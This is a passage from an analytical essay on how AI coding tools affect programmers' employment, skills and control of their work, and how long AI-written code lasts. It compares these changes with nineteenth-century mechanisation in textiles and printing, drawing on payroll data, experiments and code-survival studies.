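Two rival explanations apply mainly to technology. One is the hiring boom of 2021 and its reversal. The other is a change in American tax law that, from 2022, stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately, which made developers more expensive to employ. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, the gap stayed essentially the same, and when they removed technology firms, it became only slightly smaller. They conclude that neither the boom nor the tax rule explains their findings.

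Leaving programmers out of the comparison is a good test for office work as a whole. If the gap remains without them, something unrelated to the technology boom is affecting young bookkeepers and customer service staff. But the test can't show how much of the fall among young programmers came from AI and how much from the boom and the tax rule.

The test for outsourcing has the same weakness. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank telling, so work sent abroad cannot be the whole explanation, but programming is among the easiest jobs to do from home or from another country. They also disagree with Lambert and Schindler, who found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and falling employment. Lambert and Schindler used different data, taken from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

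Young workers' jobs in occupations exposed to AI grew by about 13 points more than other young workers' jobs up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30 points relative to those other jobs. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A return to normal does not explain the other 17 points, which took exposed jobs below their relative level in 2018 and 2019.

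Firms that use ADP are larger than average and have more exposed jobs. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's payroll records. Most of the difference is in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points.

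In a summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI caused the gap. For programmers, Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot provides some of the missing evidence. It found that hiring fell at the firms that happened to adopt the tool early, which a national boom or tax change would not explain. The case that AI has reduced hiring of programmers is therefore fairly strong, but it is uncertain how much AI contributed to the national slowdown among beginners.

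### Layoffs blamed on AI

Company announcements suggest larger job losses than payroll records do. Narayanan and Kapoor examined software layoffs that the press or the companies had linked to AI and concluded that nearly all had other causes.

In February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced 4,000 job cuts. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made smaller teams possible. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there, who quit after refusing a 75% raise, wrote that she had seen very limited productivity gains from AI.

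Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI, which he said wrote 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and Snap had lost money in every full year since going public. About 150 of the cuts were in the division that made augmented-reality products. If AI had been the reason, Snap should have cut programming jobs throughout the company.

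Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May along with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the two, but Intuit's chief executive said that the cuts had nothing to do with AI and that the company was removing layers of management.

New York State has a more systematic record. Since March 2025, its legal notice of a mass layoff has included a box for firms to tick if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off.

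I would give this record less weight than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Nobody verifies the firms' answers, and a firm has little to gain by telling the state that machines replaced its staff. It may gain by telling investors so, because blaming AI sounds better than admitting that it hired too many people. In a survey cited in the essay, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI for this kind of reason. Firms therefore probably understate AI's role to the state and overstate it to investors.

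In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as a sign that executives have believed misleading stories.

That is likely for many of them. But where managers cut jobs because they expected too much of AI, those expectations still caused the losses. Firms that cut too early will have to hire again, as most of the British respondents expect, but firms that cut because the tools worked will not.

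Evidence since June has not settled the argument. In October 2026 Tech Times UK reported that Amazon was making new cuts to its corporate staff while planning to spend $220 billion on AI, and that it wanted former employees back for AI jobs. Cutting staff to pay for data centres is different from having AI do their work. Arguing against Narayanan and Kapoor, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. This is the best sign so far that layoffs are part of the adjustment, at least in California, the state with the most technology firms.

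Layoffs are a poor measure of lost work in a trade that people often leave. The Bureau expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers over the next decade. About 18,500 of those are new jobs, and the other 87,600 replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers stopped replacing leavers, the number of jobs would shrink by more than 4% a year without any layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite this turnover to support their case, but it makes the lack of layoffs weak evidence against displacement.

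### Who loses the work

Many older compositors lost their trade to the Linotype, but in programming AI has so far tended to hurt beginners more than experienced workers. Someone has to judge whether an AI tool's output is right, and experienced programmers are better at that. The short, well-defined tasks that firms used to give to beginners are also the easiest to hand to an AI agent.

The Linotype also led employers to take on fewer apprentices, but this helped end a surplus of printers, and newcomers still filled most of the jobs that older men left.

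Hand spinners lost work in villages far from the new mills. By contrast, employment of young Americans in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen most in the regions where the technology industry is strongest. It fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. A graduate in Seattle can move more easily than a farm labourer's wife in Essex could, but no booming district elsewhere is short of junior programmers.

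Victorian bootmaking is the closest match, because that craft also shrank as young men stopped entering it. The boys who stayed out had usually not trained for it yet, but a student who began a four-year computing degree in autumn 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, had already paid for the training by the time junior jobs became scarce.

People who are never hired are also hard to count. They don't appear in layoff notices, and they show up in payroll records only as a gap between two lines on a graph. Schneider had a similar difficulty with the spinners and had to look for the missing work parish by parish.

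## Are programmers losing their skills?

Firms have cut back mainly on the programming jobs that need the least experience, which would be odd if AI had made the work easy. Yet many programmers say that AI is deskilling them. They use the word for several changes, each of which needs its own evidence. A programmer may lose an ability or never acquire it. Employers may be able to hire people with less training for the same job, which is deskilling in the strict sense and matters most for pay. Employers may also gain more control over the pace and method of work.

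Workers can forget a skill, their job can come to require less skill, or they can lose control over their pace of work, and any of these can happen without the others. A programmer may forget one skill while the job comes to demand others. Linotype operators needed nearly all of the hand compositor's skill, but their employers set minimum outputs and kept raising them.

### Braverman and Kraft

The American writer Harry Braverman treated all three changes as one process in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from the work itself, then divide that work into simple tasks. Suppose a program takes ten hours of design and thirty of routine coding, and someone who can do both costs $80 an hour. The program costs $3,200. If the employer gives the coding to people who earn $40 an hour, the program costs $2,000. The coders never learn to design,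 so they depend on managers to tell them what to do and have little power to object to the pace.

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied this argument to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). According to *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, in *Communications of the ACM*, Kraft thought that managers were using three new practices to turn programming from a craft into routine work. Structured programming limited programmers to a few standard ways of ordering the steps in a program. Ready-made modules reduced the amount of new code they wrote. "Chief programmer teams" put one expert in charge of several assistants. Kraft accepted that the methods' inventors had not meant to deskill anyone. Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, published a similar argument two years later. Kraft and Greenbaum were both surprised that programmers complained about their managers but did not resist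 them.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1978) harshly criticised Kraft in *A book review*, complaining that he gave almost no evidence. Kraft had written, for example, that managers routinely replaced older programmers with cheaper young ones. Dijkstra could not believe that any manager he had met would do so when competent people were so scarce. In his view, machines had taken over the clerical parts of programming and left the difficult parts, while customers were asking for more ambitious programs. He thought older programmers with little formal training might struggle to find work because the job had become too hard for them rather than too easy.

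Dijkstra was hardly neutral, since he was the best-known advocate of structured programming. The following decades mostly proved him right, though.

### Earlier attempts to mechanise programming

In the early 1950s programmers wrote instructions in codes that worked on only one type of machine. IBM's compiler for the FORTRAN language, released in 1957, let people write something close to algebra, which it translated into the machine's instructions.

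Employers wanted such tools partly because programmers were scarce and expensive. In *Software as Labor Process*, Ensmenger and Aspray describe a shortage so severe that New York firms gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison. A 1967 study found 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Ensmenger and Aspray argue that high-level languages, structured programming and software engineering all reflected employers' concerns about finding, training and managing programmers, which supports Kraft's view of employers' motives.

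At a NATO conference in 1968, Douglas McIlroy of Bell Laboratories called for an industry of mass-produced software components. He wanted programmers to choose standard routines from a catalogue, with versions that differed in speed, size and accuracy, as engineers choose electronic parts. Hitachi opened a "software factory" in Japan the following year, and the System Development Corporation, a large American contractor, tried one in the 1970s. These factories gave programmers standard tools and procedures and encouraged them to reuse code. The American one lasted only a few years, while Japanese firms kept theirs much longer. From the 1980s other companies sold tools that let office workers build simple programs from forms and diagrams, and the latest versions are called no-code tools.

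None of this turned programming into routine work. Ensmenger and Aspray quote a 1994 article's complaint that artisans still wrote most code by hand. McIlroy's components did arrive, but mostly as free libraries, packages of code that programmers add to their own programs and have to learn to use. *The Future of Development Environments with AI Foundation Models* (Hu, Kula and Treude, 2025) reports on a meeting of 33 researchers in Japan. One group there argued that compilers and libraries had let teams take on larger problems instead of shrinking, and that demand had grown.

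Kraft expected the trade to fill up with routine coders, but the job closest to that description, "computer programmer" in American statistics, was shrinking long before AI could write code. Communications of the ACM also published the claim that structured programming has largely disappeared. This is doubtful, because nearly every modern programming language has the method's rules built in. The method's spread is worse for Kraft's theory than its disappearance would be, since programmers everywhere adopted it and did not become cheap to hire.

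### What people learn when AI writes the code

Learning a new library is an ordinary part of a programmer's job, so it was a good test of how AI affects ability. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Nearly all had at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and a randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

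Those who had used AI scored about four points lower out of 27, a difference that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. They finished slightly sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program goes wrong. The typical person without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes, while the typical AI user had run into one. The trial came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

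Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
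| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the trial proves, as many readers believed, that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need to learn Trio for their jobs. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user than a chat assistant does.

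In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computing students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own programs. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, its former users did only slightly better than the others, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for their more accurate starting programs. Most participants still preferred the agent.

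How much this matters depends on how often people need to understand the code later. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of code by hand and another with a chat assistant. They then planted errors in both, and in a third piece that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their handwritten code, 80% in their AI-assisted code and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Writing by hand took almost 25 minutes on average, against about 14 and a half with AI, but searching the AI-assisted code took half a minute longer than searching the handwritten code. AI saved about ten minutes on these small tasks, but the extra search time and missed errors could be much greater for a large program that people maintain for years.

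Results from education are more mixed. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three programming problems. Those who used ChatGPT got better marks than those who didn't (89% against 69%) but remembered less about the problems and their solutions, immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten earlier studies covering a total of 1,069 people learning to program. They found no clear effect overall, and gains appeared only where students could also use AI in the exam.

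Outside programming, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI helped students learn. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had the same amount of time to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 4 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who mostly asked AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. AI appears to help people learn when it explains and to hold them back when it does the work, which is a coding agent's main purpose.

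Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If programmers are similar, the risk to skills is greatest for beginners.

All of these experiments measure what people failed to learn, so they can't show whether experienced programmers are losing abilities they already had. The evidence on that is mostly self-reported. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards, and all but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The survey doesn't show how often either happened, and long before AI, programmers were copying code from the internet without fully understanding it. *Cognitive Debt in the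 GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 blog posts and other writings by practitioners, warns that developers may not notice the loss of understanding while the code works and passes its tests.

### Does the job need less training?

Many critics see an obvious link between AI and cheaper labour. Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* describes how the head of Claude Code runs five agents at once. Newport uses Braverman to predict that if other programmers do the same, there will be fewer and worse-paid jobs, because supervising agents takes much less skill than writing good code.

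Some evidence suggests that agents can make up for a lack of programming knowledge on small programs. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew little about web programming produced first versions as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, provided they had the agent. Office workers who aren't programmers are also making software with agents. No study cited here counts how many of their programs other people come to rely on, so it is hard to tell whether they are doing work that a programmer would have done or making things that nobody would have paid a programmer to make.

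Employers' behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. American vacancies have shifted towards experienced engineers, as has hiring at firms that adopted Copilot. The pattern looks similar in South Korea, where *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) cites figures in which only 4.4% of information technology job postings were entry-level. It also cites a panel of Korean software experts, who said that employers now put problem-solving, knowledge of the customer's field and the ability to use AI ahead of technical coding skill.

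One finding in Yu and Moon fits the idea of lower requirements. Among 11 million British job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, the share of AI jobs that required a degree fell by 15%. But those are jobs working on AI, not programming jobs in general, and employers may have replaced the degree with other tests of skill.

Latif and colleagues describe what the new expertise looks like in practice. They watched 14 developers, who put much of their planning into instruction files, build an application with their own tools. These files give the agent a project's rules each time it starts work. Writing them well seems difficult. Latif and colleagues cite a study of 238 such files that found at least one recognised flaw in more than 99% of them and an average of more than ten per file.

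The strict claim that AI is deskilling programmers has little support so far. However, the hiring data mostly reflect the use of tools that are now out of date, and an agent that needed less supervision would give firms less reason to pay for experience.

### Who sets the pace?

Programmers can lose control of their work even when the work stays difficult. The best-known accounts come from Amazon and appeared in a 2025 New York Times report, which the blog post *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* reproduces. Three engineers said managers had been pressing them to use AI, had raised output goals and had become less forgiving about deadlines. One said his team was about half the size it had been a year earlier but had to produce roughly as much code. Another said a website feature that once took a few weeks now often had to be ready in a few days. Teams managed this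 partly by holding fewer meetings to gather feedback and consider other designs.

The engineers compared themselves with Amazon's warehouse workers. Robots now bring shelves to the people who pick items from them. Amazon says it has hired hundreds of thousands of people since introducing the robots, but each picker now handles hundreds of items an hour instead of dozens, and some complain that the job has become repetitive and exhausting.

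The labour economist Lawrence Katz, whom the report quotes, thinks the change has to do with monitoring. A complicated project used to take a month or two, and nobody could easily tell whether the programmer was working hard. When each step takes a day or two, a manager can check. Braverman thought that managers gained control by making work simpler. At Amazon they seem to have gained it by speeding work up and making it easier to measure, while the engineers still had to check a great deal of AI-written code.

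Three people are a small sample of Amazon's engineers, and one engineer said AI had made her only modestly more efficient. Amazon replied that it regularly reviews whether teams have enough staff, and that it uses AI to support engineers' expertise, not to replace it. But other firms have also set targets. Shopify told its staff in April 2025 that it would ask about AI use in performance reviews. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, however, longer hours explained little of the gain.

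The late 2026 survey by Latif and colleagues found that developers still had a good deal of control over how they worked. They left the typing to AI agents, but kept the decisions they considered critical and set deliberate limits on what work they would hand over. Money was a newer constraint. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text of about a word or less, and developers considered this cost when choosing a model or deciding whether to accept its code. Programmers in richer countries may worry less about the bill, but firms everywhere can see how much each developer spends.

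### From stonemasons to carpenters

Optimists reply that programming skill is moving from writing code to deciding what to build, designing it and checking the result. *From Stonemasons to Carpenters* (Hilton, 2026) makes this argument most clearly, using the example of bridge building. Masons once built bridges by laying one stone on another. Hilton's grandfather built concrete bridges in California, but he was a carpenter, because the crews spent most of their time building the wooden moulds that shaped the concrete.

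In Hilton's comparison, code is the concrete, and tests, documentation and automatic checks are the forms that shape it. A programmer who used to build a system line by line now specifies how it should behave from the outside, and the agent fills in the rest. Everyone becomes something of a product manager, deciding what is worth building. Programmers should also learn design faster, because they see the effects of a decision almost immediately instead of weeks or months later. Hilton notes that the comparison is imperfect because a crew pours concrete once, while an agent can rewrite a program repeatedly as people learn what was wrong with the last version.

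A more serious weakness is that the comparison describes the new work but not who gets it. Masons did not necessarily become carpenters, and most compositors did not become page designers. In software, the new skills also depend on the old ones. A carpenter can build forms for concrete without knowing how to cut stone, but a programmer who checks code needs to be able to read it and guess where it might fail. This skill suffered most in the trial by Shen and Tamkin.

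Not everyone agrees that people will need these skills. The programmer Harper Reed told the New York Times that it would be crazy for workers in a car factory to measure every angle by hand, now that machines do the work. Factory workers don't need to because their machines repeat one operation within known limits, but a coding agent writes something different each time, so for now somebody has to be able to tell whether its code is right. Better AI reviewers could weaken this objection.

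### Where would the next experts come from?

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions among developers, quotes one who called the problem a "Catch-22". Using AI well takes engineering experience, but engineers have so far gained that experience by working without AI.

Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates who hoped to join them. They found that seniors were giving AI the small repairs and routine features they once gave to new colleagues. Beginners used to learn from these jobs by making mistakes in code that mattered a little and having someone more experienced correct them. University does not make up for this, because a student who works without AI falls behind when the rest of the class uses it. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts. The younger group had not started work,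 so the evidence about workplaces comes only from the seniors.

Other ways into the trade are closing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports a sharp contraction among coding bootcamps, which teach programming in a few months. One of them, Momentum Learning, closed in April 2024 and blamed AI's effect on entry-level jobs. The review warns that firms that hire no juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years.

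This may not be enough to persuade any single firm to train people. A firm that pays to train a beginner can lose them to a competitor. The System Development Corporation faced this problem in the 1950s. Ensmenger and Aspray report that it trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts between 1956 and 1961, because nobody else could supply them, and then struggled to keep them. The mills at Lowell invested more in their weavers' skill once the women were likely to stay. Firms today have less reason to train beginners, since a senior engineer with an agent can do the work that used to justify a beginner's wages.

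Most of the proposed remedies would change the tools. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should help developers learn while they work. ChatGPT and Claude Code already have modes that explain more or leave some of the work to the user. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents should write simpler code, which their participants understood better, and should discourage people from pasting in a task without thinking about it. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) proposes instead to train newcomers to divide up problems, instruct agents, review their work and judge when not to use them.

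Some programmers limit their own use of AI. In interviews by Oertel and colleagues, seven participants said they asked AI for only small pieces of code at a time, and seven avoided it for hobby projects or when learning something new. Such limits are easier to keep at home than in a job with an output target. Employers could set aside time for working this way, much as the typographical union's branches agreed to reduced pay while printers learned the Linotype, but good evidence on such company training schemes is lacking. The experiments also cover very short periods. Bergh and Vassar waited two days before their second test, whereas a beginner usually needs several years to become a senior engineer.

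## Is cheap software thrown away?

It matters less that programmers don't understand AI-written code if they discard it before it needs repair. Loy's essay on industrial software predicts a boom in such disposable programs. Loy argues that industrial production creates pressure to make too many poor goods, however careful the producers are, because once a thing is cheap enough to make, junk brings the most sales, profit and reach. Examples include paperback genre fiction and ultraprocessed food. The essay suggests that people may soon make, share and discard small programs on the scale of social media.

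*Fast Fashion for Code* (2026) credits Samir Talwar with the phrase in its title and compares AI-written code to a $5 shirt, which does work as a shirt. It mainly argues that power is passing from developers to the few companies that own the AI models. It also points out that cheap code, like cheap clothing, leaves other people to deal with the damage. Buyers of cheap clothes don't live beside the 39,000 tonnes of clothing dumped in Chile's Atacama Desert each year, and a firm that sells poor code may not be the one that has to repair it. According to *Disposable Software*, a shirt took nearly 500 hours to make in 1750 and cost about $3,500 in today's money, while a T-shirt now costs under $5. The essay gives no source for these figures. It also claims that clothes once lasted a lifetime. Some may have, but people also had good reason to keep patching a shirt that took so long to make.

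Loy accepts that the comparison with clothing has limits, because programmers build new things out of old components in a way that tailors cannot. Griffith objects in *Eight Software Markets That AI Will Transform Differently* that Loy treats software as a single market. Other critics point out that factories often make better goods than craftsmen, since they can spread the cost of careful testing over thousands of copies. Unlike clothing, code doesn't wear out, but a program that nobody touches can still stop working when the operating system or another program it relies on changes.

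### Did machines make worse cloth?

According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the spinning inventions made yarn much firmer and more regular as well as faster to produce. Machine weaving improved quality much less.

In *The Steam Loom*, an extract from an 1823 history of the cotton trade, Guest explains where that gain came from. When a hand weaver knocked a thread tight, a slightly harder or softer blow changed the thickness of the cloth. Even an experienced weaver found it hard to start again with the same force after a break of some hours. The power loom struck every blow with the same force. Guest was an enthusiast for the machines, but his mechanical point is sound. More even cloth was not necessarily more durable, though. Indian spinners and weavers made finer muslins than British machines could, and some British writers of the time thought that Indian muslins also kept their appearance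 longer.

Some manufacturers used machines to make bad cloth. From about 1813, firms around Batley in Yorkshire ground up woollen rags and spun the fibres again. They called the product shoddy, which came to mean anything badly made. Later in the century, some Lancashire firms filled thin export cloth with so much starch and china clay that it lost much of its weight in the first wash. The pressure towards poor goods that Loy describes was real, but it did not drive out good cloth. It was not new either. The Luddites had complained about stockings that fell apart because employers cut corners on hand-driven frames.

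The biggest change was the fall in price. Britain exported about seven times as much cotton cloth in 1850 as in 1814 (1,385 million yards, up from 192 million), but the value of its cotton exports rose only about 40%, from £20.0 million to £28.3 million (Sandberg, *Lancashire in Decline*, 1974). Mechanisation was not the only reason, since prices in general fell after the Napoleonic Wars. Bessen notes that ordinary people used the cheaper cloth to own more clothes.

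For more than a century after the power loom came into wide use, families kept mending clothes, cutting them down for children and selling them second-hand. Throwaway clothing depended on several later changes. Polyester reached the shops in the 1950s. Sewing still took one person at each machine, so clothing firms moved the work to countries with low wages. Retailers then cut the time to get a new design into shops from seasons to weeks, as Logic's *Fast Software* describes.

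Mending clothes declined largely because it became expensive compared with buying new ones. In a rich country, the time it takes to darn a sock is worth more than a new pair. AI may not change software in the same way, because a coding agent can both repair old programs and write new ones. If repairing and writing programs become cheaper together, people have no new reason to prefer replacement.

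### Cheap print and discarded type

Loy's example from printing is also one-sided. Publishers used cheap paper and fast presses to sell penny serials and dime novels, which few people kept, but they also sold good books at low prices. Everyman's Library offered classics from 1906 at a shilling each, and in 1935 Penguin included Ernest Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms* among its first ten sixpenny paperbacks. A daily newspaper has a short life because its news goes stale, however well made it is.

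Cheap print became physically less durable because of its paper. In the later nineteenth century, paper mills replaced rags with wood pulp, and the resulting paper turns brown and brittle within decades. Libraries have since spent a great deal of money copying old newspapers before they crumble, a cost that did not fall on the publishers who had saved money on the paper.

Barnett noticed two effects of cheap typesetting that are closer to what programmers now do. One was that editors were much less reluctant to cancel machine-set text than hand-set text, because a column took hours to set by hand and far less time on a Linotype. The editors discarded the type before printing, so readers never saw the waste and probably got a better choice of articles.

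Programmers can treat code the same way. *Disposable Software* estimates that an attempt costs about $20 of AI use, so a programmer who dislikes the result can delete it and ask again. Some discarded code is like cancelled type, and throwing it away doesn't show how long the finished program will last. These discarded attempts may also explain a little of why the amount of code has grown hugely while the amount of finished software has grown only slightly. But a programmer may need an hour to see that a change is wrong, while an editor could judge a column quickly.

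The Linotype also led most offices that had it to give up "plate matter", the ready-made text that newspapers bought on metal plates. Barnett calls plate matter an undesirable substitute for a paper's own text, but its use had been growing for years because hand composition cost so much. The parallel in software is a firm that cancels a subscription and builds the program itself. The evidence on how many firms do this is mixed so far.

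Shared code libraries resemble plate matter too. When a programmer uses one, its maintainers find and fix the faults for everyone. When an agent writes its own version instead, the program's owner takes on that work. Newspapers didn't have this problem because a column needs no maintenance after it is printed.

### How long AI-written code lasts

GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, gave the first warning that AI code might be short-lived. It analysed changes from 2020 to 2023 and found that programmers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of lines within two weeks. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, called this worry the "disposable code hypothesis" and tested it on AI agents. They followed almost 650,000 lines in 215 open-source projects, from the day each project accepted them until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of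 2025. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, did a similar study of 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026.

| Lines that someone later changed or deleted | Agents' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, each accepted change counted equally | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues, each line counted equally | 23.4% | 30.1% |
| Xia and Miller, all lines | 24.2% | 34.4% |
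| Xia and Miller, lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The raw percentages make the agents' code look somewhat more durable than it is. In Xia and Miller's data the agents' lines were newer on average, so people had had less time to change them, and busy projects rewrite all their code more often. When they compared code within the same project and allowed for its age, the agents' lines changed 11% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues found that the agents' lines changed 17% more slowly than human lines in the same project, but only when they gave each accepted change equal weight.

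They use an invented project that accepts 100 changes to show why the weighting matters. One change adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody edits afterwards. The short-lived code makes up 91% of the lines but 1% of the changes.

Human and AI lines changed at practically the same rate in the first two weeks, the period GitClear's warning was based on. People altered 9.6% of human lines, 8.3% of the lines from Copilot, Codex and other agents that work under a developer's supervision, and 12.0% of the lines from Devin, which its makers sold as an autonomous engineer.

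Other studies had reached conflicting answers, so the same researchers reanalysed the code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). They tried 88 combinations of reasonable choices, such as whether to count a renamed variable as a change. Code from the supervised agents tended to last longer than human code, and the choices altered the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the answer depended on the method. Of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, 15 showed Devin's lines changing sooner than human lines when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, but only 3 did once they allowed for one edit in one project altering thousands of lines.

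On this evidence, agents' code in serious open-source projects is not disposable. But Rahman and colleagues selected only projects with releases, several contributors and a reasonable amount of activity, and counted only code that the projects had accepted. A program that someone wrote and abandoned within days would not be in the data.

Code can also last because it is neglected, since the lines of an abandoned program never change. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, and concluded that the AI-generated files are not a severe burden so far. Developers may also change these files less often because they are afraid to. Rahman and colleagues looked for signs that faults were emerging late and found few. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the later commits that changed agents' code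 and 32.5% of those that changed human code, which is not a clear difference.

### Bugs, copies and security flaws

Xia and Miller did find that, within the same project, people and agents corrected the agents' lines at a rate 49% higher than human lines, mostly to fix bugs. The absolute difference in the table is small, and it may depend on how the researchers sorted the commits. They used keyword rules, with an AI model for unclear cases, and one of them checked 100 results by hand and agreed with nearly all. Rahman and colleagues got a different answer on their own data when they changed the sorting method, and found that keyword rules alone agree poorly with human judgement. The extra bug-fixing is therefore plausible but not yet well established.

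Xia and Miller's other results are harder to explain away. For the same amount of code, an automatic checker counted 14% more security warnings from agents than from people, and 51% more serious ones. The rate of later work on agents' code, relative to human code, was also about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of changes that a project accepted without review. That is a bad sign for firms like the one that doubled its output partly by having people review a smaller share of its changes.

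*93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* repeats a claim by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, that AI-written code has 2.74 times as many security flaws as human code. It also quotes a test by Veracode, a security company, in which 45% of AI-generated code contained a well-known type of flaw. Both companies profit from worry about security, and Xia and Miller's comparison within projects gives a much smaller gap. According to Black Duck, another security company, the average codebase went from 280 known vulnerabilities to 581 in a year, but such a count also rises when people get better at finding flaws.

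Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checks on about 300,000 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of these problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project, so the code containing them had not been thrown away. Tests do not catch every problem in AI code. Bavota (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, sorted developers' complaints about AI code into 87 types, and many are not errors in what the program does.

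GitClear has since studied 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026, this time with the software company GitKraken. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these changes since the period before AI tools spread:

| What GitClear counted | Change |
|---|---|
| Repeated blocks of five or more lines | up 81% |
| Code that programmers moved so as to reuse it | down 70% |
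| Edits to code that nobody had touched for a year | down 74% |
| New code that calls existing functions | down 35% |
| Code that hides errors instead of dealing with them | up 47% |

Repeated code is harder to maintain because anyone who finds a fault in one copy has to find the other copies too. Hidden errors are worse, because the program keeps running and a user discovers the wrong result.

These figures fit the idea that people mend code less when new code is cheap, but AI may not account for all of the change. GitClear identified only a quarter of the commits as AI-assisted. Those commits could hardly cause a 70% fall in reuse by themselves unless they were far larger than the rest or GitClear missed a good deal of AI use. The size of the trend also varies between reports. *Fast Fashion for Code* cites an earlier GitClear finding of an eightfold rise in repeated blocks, far more than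 81%. GitClear's chief executive told LeadDev that duplication had lately been growing more slowly.

GitClear also has a result that supports the optimists. Its *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that the heaviest AI users produce 4 to 10 times as much durable code as people who don't use AI, and 9 times as much code that they soon rewrite. GitClear warns that part of the difference reflects who uses AI most. Still, someone who writes far more code can throw away more of it and also keep more.

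AI code should be compared with the code human programmers actually wrote, which was seldom ideal. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) rates 86% of the code it examined below the consultancy's recommended standard for ease of maintenance. Much of that code must be older than coding agents.

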